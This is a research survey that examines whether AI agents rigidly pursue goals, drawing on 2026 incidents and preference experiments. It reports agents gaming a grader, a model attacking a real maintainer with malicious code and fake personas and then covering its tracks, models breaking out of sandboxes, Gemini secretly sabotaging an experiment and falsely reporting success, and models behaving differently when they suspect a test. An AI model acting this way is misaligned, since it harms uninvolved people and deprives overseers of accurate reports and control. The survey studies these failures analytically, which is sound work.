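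Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an account by Google DeepMind of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread through their shared library, and the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. In such cases, it is hard to know how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another case, in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board. Those that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decided what each agent would see.

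Most of the models Vaid tested did not cheat when alone but did cheat in other cases, so they were not rigidly devoted to either passing the tests or following the rule. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. That may reflect its training, but it does not show that Anthropic's models generally avoid copying cheats. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

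## Cases in which models pursued a task too far

An agent that leaves the wrong stocks unsold does too little for its assigned goal, but in 2026 AI developers and testers also reported agents that did too much. These agents continued a task by means that nobody had authorised and that could have hurt uninvolved people. Of all the evidence from current models, these cases look most like the paperclip story, so it is worth asking whether a fixed goal explains each one.

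### The test of July 2026

The most serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it gave several models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers wanted to measure the most the models could do, so they gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

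Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that was not part of the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

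AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of its 35 runs. Even Mythos 5 took no such actions in about four out of five runs.

AISI attributes the overreach partly to persistence, since the agent had a difficult objective and kept looking for a way to achieve it. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs the agent overreached even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. It deceived strangers to get a flag that was worth nothing outside the exercise. To find out whether it would have done so whatever the consequences, researchers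 had to change its circumstances and see what it did.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before the agent submitted the code. The agent had been working from a summary of its earlier work. They edited this summary and let the agent continue, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions.

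The researchers first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the internet connection was live, and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They ran each version 25 times. A run counted as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

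The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 in place. But once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked directly in a separate question, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

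Finally, the researchers added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find it concerning that the ban ever failed. But the drop from 25 runs to 3 is also evidence against the idea that the model would do anything for the flag. The summary already described the maintainer as real and out of scope, so the new section added hardly any information beyond the order itself. A model that pursued only the flag would have had no more reason to obey the order than to respect the maintainer's interests, unless it expected to lose the flag by disobeying.

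One of the clarifications stated that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. An agent that attacks only to reach the flag should become less likely to attack after learning this, just as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for food they no longer wanted. Mythos 5 carried on, which looks more like a habit. However, the summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may have been continuing its own record, as the trading agents seem to have done. It may also have rejected the clarification, since it said more and more often, when the researchers questioned it during the attack, that attacking would help with the task.

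### Whether the model thought its target was real

Capture-the-flag exercises are games, and the people in them are usually invented. Deceiving an invented maintainer is no worse than bluffing at poker. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the maintainer as simulated, so it may have been only playing a role. If it believed this, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

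The model's arguments make an honest mistake less likely. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. By the same reasoning, a student stuck on an exam question could conclude that the teacher wants her to open the locked desk.

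All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also became more likely to state this conclusion as the attack went on. Yet another model judged that what Mythos 5 had observed in the meantime was evidence against the conclusion in 18 of 25 runs and neutral in 6.

Anthropic found similar reasoning in a separate incident. A testing partner had told Mythos 5 that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used a password or key leaked from one of those systems to enter a company's database. It kept describing the internet as a simulation. The investigators later showed other copies of the model single results from the run, without the preceding context, and those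 copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system.

People reason like this too. Someone who finds a wallet and wants to keep the money may readily conclude that the owner is rich, an excuse he wouldn't need if he cared only about the money. Mythos 5's excuses may similarly show that it had some tendency to avoid harm, but that pursuing the task distorted its view of the facts enough to override that tendency. The excuses may also have been partly for an audience, since Anthropic reports that the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

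A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour, and many attacks had no explicit reasoning about harm. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacks included any, depending on the model. The rest look more like carelessness than a decision that the flag was worth the damage.

In Anthropic's own incident, the model's belief about whether the internet was real did make some difference. When the investigators replayed the incident with stronger hints that it was real, Mythos 5 continued, but it stopped when they gave it unambiguous evidence. It is unclear why the 16 clarifications did not have the same effect in the other case. They were notes in a summary, and the model sometimes noticed that parts of the summary contradicted each other.

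### What the instructions left open

AISI told the agents that certain computers were off limits but did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. The testers had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. AISI also told the agents, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Even so, a locksmith hired to test a bank's vault does not need to be told to leave the neighbours' houses alone. The loose wording may explain why the agent looked beyond the simulated network, but it is a poor explanation for why the agent invented people to pressure a stranger.

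Ambiguity explains more of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in another of the misconfigured exercises that Anthropic investigated, in which the model attacked a company. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise and was reachable from the exercise network. The model had been reckless, but it went ahead significantly less often when the investigators replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

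Two other models in Anthropic's investigation fit the description of rigid goal-seeking even less well. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outside systems but stopped as soon as it realised they were real. In most replays it went on attacking, so its stopping was partly luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it could not. An agent that tries to quit is not rigidly pursuing its goal, but it may still do damage if it cannot quit.

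Anthropic found no sign in any of these incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned exercise. If the models were pursuing a goal, it came with the task and would presumably have ended with it. These incidents fit the claim that an agent may use extreme means to reach a goal, but they don't support the claim that it will never give the goal up.

### Capability or training

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such overreach is. In each, the agent began with a record of many failed attempts on a permitted target. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

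| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
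| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of these figures suggest that overreach increases with capability. The rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. A more capable model can get past obstacles that stop a weaker one. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly held back for practical reasons, so its record is not good evidence of restraint. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its long reasoning before the exercise ended, so its figure may also be too low.

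But the rate then fell from 60 per cent in Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in its own tests. An agent could complete some of these only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 was the most likely of the tested models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so less often.

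Such large differences between successive models from the same company suggest that capability alone does not produce overreach. Capability seems to limit how far a model can go, while something else affects whether it tries. Ordinary testing may not reveal the difference before release. Anthropic, for example, had judged Mythos 5's behaviour to be roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's before releasing it.

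Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They had little information about the training, and Anthropic's internal findings only partly fit this explanation. If the rewards directly encouraged biased reasoning, one would expect it to become more common during reinforcement learning, but it occurred without becoming more common. Adding more training environments designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence that training can weaken the tendency, even though nobody has found where it came from.

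The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's own reconstruction of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, far above their rates in the table. These two models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

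### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are fake, or better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, so either suspicion can distort the results.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first problem. In 89 per cent of its runs, it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence that it would attack a real person. But a model's statement that it is in a simulation does not show that it would behave well outside one, since Mythos 5 made such statements about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model calls its surroundings simulated.

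The second problem is that the encouraging results are hard to interpret. In 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment. Later Anthropic models did so much more often and also attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models attacked less because they had become more careful or because they had become better at recognising tests.

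If a model behaved better when it suspected it was being tested, it would also be harder to tell whether it was rigidly pursuing a goal. A scheming model, as Carlsmith describes it, might behave well only when watched. A model with no lasting goal might have learned to be cautious in certain situations but fail to recognise others that call for just as much caution. Both would look safer in tests than in use.

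### Overriding the user and helping too much

Agents also overreach by working against their assigned task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in invented workplaces and looked for serious failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini secretly disabled the key part of the experiment, let it run and reported success.

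Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but nearly always told the team. Gemini was sabotaging its assigned task, so a fixed devotion to that task can't explain its behaviour. It seems to have acted on a value of its own, like the coding agents that drifted towards security and privacy. But there were limits to how far it pursued that value, since it admitted what it had done when the project leader asked directly about unreported changes, although a lie would have protected the result it was after.

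In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help conceal a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice, drafted an evasive reply to one of them and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but then refused to invent a record of the board's approval. In a similar run, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice and later warned the investors not to rely on it, although the founder had told it to stop acting. Competing tendencies to obey, to be honest and to protect the victims could explain all three runs, which a single fixed goal could hardly do.

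These transcripts show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues kept adjusting the sabotage scenario to bring out failures, mainly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might fail as badly in scenarios designed around them. The researchers also mention a case outside any test, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A single episode like this gives no way to check whether spite, determination or something else caused the behaviour.

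Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests, and found no cases as serious as its four known incidents. In most of those runs, the model probably had no opportunity to affect anyone outside, so the search does not show how often a model would misuse one.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The same attack could result from a goal pursued at any cost, unclear instructions, habit, role-play or a response to signs of a test. To distinguish between these causes, researchers can change one feature of a scenario and keep the rest the same.

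| Explanation | Change to the scenario | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at any cost | Forbid each harmful route in turn | The agent looks for another harmful route |
| Unclear instructions | State in the original instructions that outsiders are off limits | The attacks stop |
| Habit | Give the agent the flag in the middle of the attack | The agent continues the attack |
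| Role-play | Present the same work as a job for a real client, with the same rules | The attacks stop |
| Response to signs of a test | Add or remove such signs without changing the task | The attack rate changes with the signs |

Giving the agent the flag would be the closest equivalent to outcome devaluation, because the attack would then serve no purpose. If the agent continued anyway, the researchers could repeat the test with the attack removed from the list of next steps, to check whether the agent had only been following its notes.

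A similar comparison would help with the sabotage scenario. If Gemini's objection caused the sabotage, the agent should leave the experiment alone when it has no reason to object, even if the project leader is just as curt. If it still interferes, the scenario may be prompting the behaviour, for instance by making the chance to interfere so conspicuous that interfering seems to be the expected next step in the story.

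Signs of a test are the hardest feature to control, because a model may notice something that the researchers have missed. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These are too few runs to show a difference, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Researchers could instead alter the model's internal representation of being in a test and run the same scenario again, much as Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader.

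## Whether language models' preferences guide their behaviour

In most of these incidents, the agents were pursuing goals people had given them. A model might also have preferences that nobody assigned and act on them whenever it could. To look for such preferences, several research groups have had models choose between two options thousands of times. They have found it much easier to show that a model ranks outcomes consistently than to show that it takes any action to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

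### Fitting a ranking to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes were drawn from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". Because a model may change its answer between attempts or favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

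They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a number. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ approaches 1 as the number grows.

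Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the bottom of the fraction is 1, and a language model chooses a kayak over a horse 69 per cent of the time and $500,000 over a kayak 84 per cent of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, the kayak's average must be 0.5 higher than the horse's, and the money's 1 higher than the kayak's. The money's average is then 1.5 higher than the horse's, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the money over the horse 93 per cent of the time. If the model usually chooses the horse, the ranking fits badly. Researchers test the fit by leaving some pairs out and predicting the model's choices between them.

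The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes tested, whereas random choices would produce them in 25 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues call these preferences coherent, meaning complete and transitive. The axioms of expected utility require more than this, so the researchers also tested lotteries. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes.

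Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. They also included outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such reversals, especially of strong preferences. This is what we would expect from the goal-preservation argument, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not show that models actively resist such changes.

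A language model can rank outcomes consistently without having the goal of bringing about the ones it ranks highest, just as a film critic can rank 500 films without trying to get the best ones shown. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about which outcomes people consider good or bad, and what they learn from it could be enough to produce a consistent ranking. Unlike a desire, a preference of this kind need not motivate any action.

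Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60 per cent of the time, so the rankings are not merely a product of the A-or-B format. But the models still only had to name a painting in a hypothetical fire.

### Offering models what they prefer

If an outcome matters to a model, the model should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes to each model's choices in each of four areas. Three areas concerned saving lives (of people of various religions, people from various countries, and animals of various species), and the fourth concerned political policies. On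 average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

Each model then entered a writing competition, in which it had to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal or a report on a technical failure, or translate a Chinese passage into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Kimi K2.5, for instance, ranked a larger child tax credit near the top of the policies and a total ban on abortion at the bottom.

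Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promises. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. Of 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties. The table leaves out ties, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean the difference between the prompts had no effect.

| First version | Second version | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|---|
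| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The request for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also changed the writing in ways that did not depend on the judges' taste. For example, it made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while working for a preferred outcome made them less than 2 words longer.

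When asked for more effort, the models did better work, and the judges could tell. But the promises might already have brought out the models' best work, whichever outcome was on offer. Zhou and Ackerman therefore compared work done for high-ranked outcomes with work done under the ordinary prompt from the effort test, which had left plenty of room for improvement. The work done for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6 per cent of these comparisons.

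They also checked whether the difference in utility was too small to matter. The win rate did not rise steadily as the gap grew, although it was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either. Smaller checks on other tasks, including mathematics and programming, also showed no reliable advantage.

This null result leaves several possibilities open. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The prompts told them not to mention the competition and to concentrate on the topic, which may have discouraged them from giving the prize any weight. The experiment also did not include the most advanced models or long tasks in which an agent has many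 ways to influence the outcome.

The results for harmful outcomes make disbelief a less convincing explanation. If the models had ignored the sponsor, a harmful prize should not have affected their writing, yet it made their essays worse. They may have been trying to lose to prevent the harm, or they may have learned in training to respond half-heartedly to any mention of harm, whatever the consequences. To test this, researchers could tell a model that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause only if its essay loses. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better, while one reacting to the mention of harm should still write badly.

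### Making models do what they choose

A model acts on a preference more directly when it chooses a task than when it works for a distant prize. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose. They treat these choices as revealed preferences because the model has to carry out what it chooses, unlike with the answers about kayaks and poverty.

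In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one always twice as long as the other, such as sorting 20 or 40 words into alphabetical order. The tedious tasks were sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the answers would have been equally long. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models.

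Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. The models may instead have been avoiding mistakes, since all three tedious tasks have correct answers and none of the creative ones do. A model that converts 160 temperatures has 160 chances to be wrong. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding a dull task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same sentence many times.

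In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers created others by letting models write about anything they liked, then having a model invent questions that those texts would answer well. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the ordinary kinds. Among the ordinary questions, the models favoured requests to explain a concept and avoided requests for product recommendations or moral judgements.

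All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which a model avoids the question instead of flattering the asker. The models preferred questions with a distressed tone, so they were not simply avoiding unhappy people. But the estimate relies on each model's own judgement of which answers would be unwelcome, and the models sometimes disagreed about this. Part of the effect may also have been caused by something else that tends to accompany unwelcome truths.

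In the third experiment, the models chose between pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. They favoured scientific and technical work over real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off the answers after 300 tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers probably did not intend many of these preferences. A company that sells help with office work, for example, has little reason to train a model to avoid sorting lists. However, the researchers could not test the models before their final training, so they could not establish where the preferences came from.

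The order of the options also strongly influenced the models' choices. The table shows how often some of the models would choose the first option if they liked both equally, calculated from Wang and colleagues' estimates of this influence.

| Model | Questions | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
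| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant answer of "A" as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. They found that their utility models fitted much better when they counted such answers as an even split. This interpretation is plausible for a model that falls back on "A" only in close cases. It is less plausible for Llama 3.3 70B, whose bias towards "A" on professional tasks was strong enough to outweigh a clear preference for the second option. A fitted ranking with the bias removed may describe a real tendency, but it would hardly ever decide what the model did.

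The bias also affects the evidence that more capable models are more consistent. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position biases, circular preferences about questions still became rarer as capability rose, but the trend for professional tasks was too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues reply that choices that depend on the order of the options are inconsistent whatever the cause. That is fair for predicting behaviour, but less position bias does not necessarily mean that a model has clearer preferences.

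### How the question changes the answer

When a model's stated and revealed preferences differ, the cause may be how researchers asked. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles a model states with the choices it makes in particular situations. For example, they might ask a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, and then have it choose "he" or "she" for a nurse and for an engineer. They found that a small change in the prompt could often reverse a model's choice.

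Some of these reversals are not contradictions. Gu and colleagues asked the model whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then asked it to imagine being a man choosing between a rich woman and a beautiful one. Someone can believe that most people prefer looks and still choose the rich woman. Wang and colleagues object more generally that the situations were hypothetical, so the choices revealed no more than other stated preferences do.

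In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much the agreement between models' stated preferences and their choices in dilemmas depends on the permitted answers. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 invented dilemmas. They measured the agreement between the two resulting rankings with a correlation that is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

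When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement between the two varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained.

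Both results make sense if a model has firm preferences about some pairs and none about others. Forcing it to choose between the others produces answers that carry little information. A model that answers "depends" may have a gap in its preferences of the kind Thornley describes, or the question may have left out something relevant. A person might give the same answer when asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness.

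Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This reminder made many models' choices agree less with their rankings, and did so consistently for the Claude models. If the rankings had summarised what guided the models, the reminder should at least not have reduced agreement.

We can infer a doctor's preferences from her diagnoses, without asking about her values. Suppose she thinks that missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is p, declaring the patient ill has an expected harm of 1 − p, and declaring the patient well has an expected harm of 4p. The first is lower whenever p is above 20 per cent. Conversely, if a doctor starts to diagnose the illness at 20 per cent, we can infer that she gives a missed case four times the weight of a false alarm.

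In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to models that could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They asked separately for the model's estimate of the probability of illness and for the costs it would use. They then calculated how many of its decisions were best given its probability estimates and either the costs it reported or the costs inferred from its decisions.

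| Model | Decisions that fit the reported costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions they were then tested on. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tests, and it is easy to find costs that fit a model that always does the same thing. Still, the low figures in the first column show that these models described their own priorities badly.

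The inferred priorities also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. When they told a model which penalties to use, its behaviour usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes it shifted the wrong way. A model can therefore act on roughly consistent priorities within one set of prompts but on different ones when the wording changes.

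Models' stated preferences can also differ from how they act in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcomes of the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model itself received. Poor planning cannot explain the errors, because the final round has no later moves to plan for.

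### Goals that models choose for themselves

Outside such experiments, people sometimes leave the choice of goal to a model. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its two or four ingredients in the right order. The recipes never changed, so the player could learn them by trial and error. After 144 rounds, the player took an unannounced test on all six potions.

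The people tended to explore, and many practised the potions in turn. They brewed the right potion in 40 per cent of the free rounds and 64 per cent of the test rounds. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than the people in the free rounds but much worse in the test. Most of the models tended to choose the same potion repeatedly. GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured potions with only two ingredients more than the people did. The main exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explored more and knew nearly all the recipes by the end.

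Molinaro and colleagues compare the repetition to reward hacking, because the models kept succeeding with a recipe they already knew. But nobody had asked the models to learn all six recipes, so a model that took its aim to be brewing the potion it had chosen was doing well. The human participants weren't asked to learn them all either, or paid extra for learning, so their exploration seems to have come from curiosity or a different understanding of the game's aim.

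Most of the models favoured the potion at the top of the list, and Qwen3 32B favoured later ones, so their persistence may have had little to do with the potion itself, even though an observer who saw only a model's choices might think it was devoted to one potion. Telling a model to behave like a human participant did little to change its choices. Asking it to reason first mostly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then rotated through the potions even more than people did.

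### Choosing something and working for it

Wang and colleagues found strong preferences, and Zhou and Ackerman found that preferences had no effect on effort. Both can be right, because a preference may decide a choice between available options without motivating extra work. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model only had to answer with a single letter to choose its preferred task. In the writing competition, the preferred outcome was outside the conversation, and the model had to treat a good essay as a means of reaching it.

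The task choices therefore show that models tend to choose some tasks over others, and some of these tendencies are strong and common to many models. They don't show that a model would make an effort to get the task it prefers. In the writing competition, the clearest sign of motivation was the models' response to being asked for effort, so it came from the instructions. Everitt and colleagues had similarly found that encouragement improved a model's work on measuring blocks.

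Preferences may have more influence when they concern the action itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment it had objected to, and coding agents broke rules that conflicted with privacy. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A model's values may often affect what it recommends or refuses without making it work harder for a distant reward.

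This matters for the idea that a capable model maximises expected utility. A model that maximised the utility function fitted to its choices would write its best essay for the outcomes it ranked highest, unless it thought that the promise would not be kept or that a better essay would not help it to win. The seven models did not behave this way, even though the function predicted their choices very well. They might still be maximising some other function, but we cannot tell which from the ranking.

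Neither kind of experiment tested for persistence or plasticity, the usual signs that a system is pursuing an outcome. Another part of the study by Wang and colleagues came closest. They gave models free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used their tools more and covered more topics in a session. But each session lasted at most ten turns, and the researchers gave the models no obstacles to overcome.

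A better test could combine the two designs by having a model sort a list of words accurately to earn one of the "leisure" questions that Wang and colleagues found popular. Since the question would arrive in the same conversation, the model would not have to trust a sponsor. If it sorted more carefully for that question than for one it disliked, its preference would have affected its effort. The researchers could then block the usual way of earning the question but leave a harder way open, or give the model the question without requiring any sorting and see whether it kept sorting.

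## Whether more capable models fail more consistently

A model that pursued its own preferences against its instructions would fail consistently, in ways that served those preferences. Some researchers instead expect capable models to fail mostly through mistakes that vary between attempts and serve no goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued for this view in 2023 and called it the hot mess theory. He observed that humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and often undermine themselves. He proposed that the more intelligent something is, the harder it generally is to explain its behaviour by a single goal.

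### A survey about intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tried out the idea in a small survey, whose design *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Four participants listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. In every category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence.

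Participants judged coherence using three questions, which were meant as different wordings of the same one: how well the pursuit of one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a hot mess that undermines itself. This sense of coherence differs from the one in decision theory.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that these questions mix several notions. A retired teacher might keep bees, sing in a choir and mend her neighbours' bicycles. No single goal explains her week, but her activities don't interfere with one another. Someone who joins a gym every January and gives up every February has a simple goal but keeps undermining it. If coherence means pursuing a single goal, a thermostat is more coherent than Google, mainly because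 it does much less.

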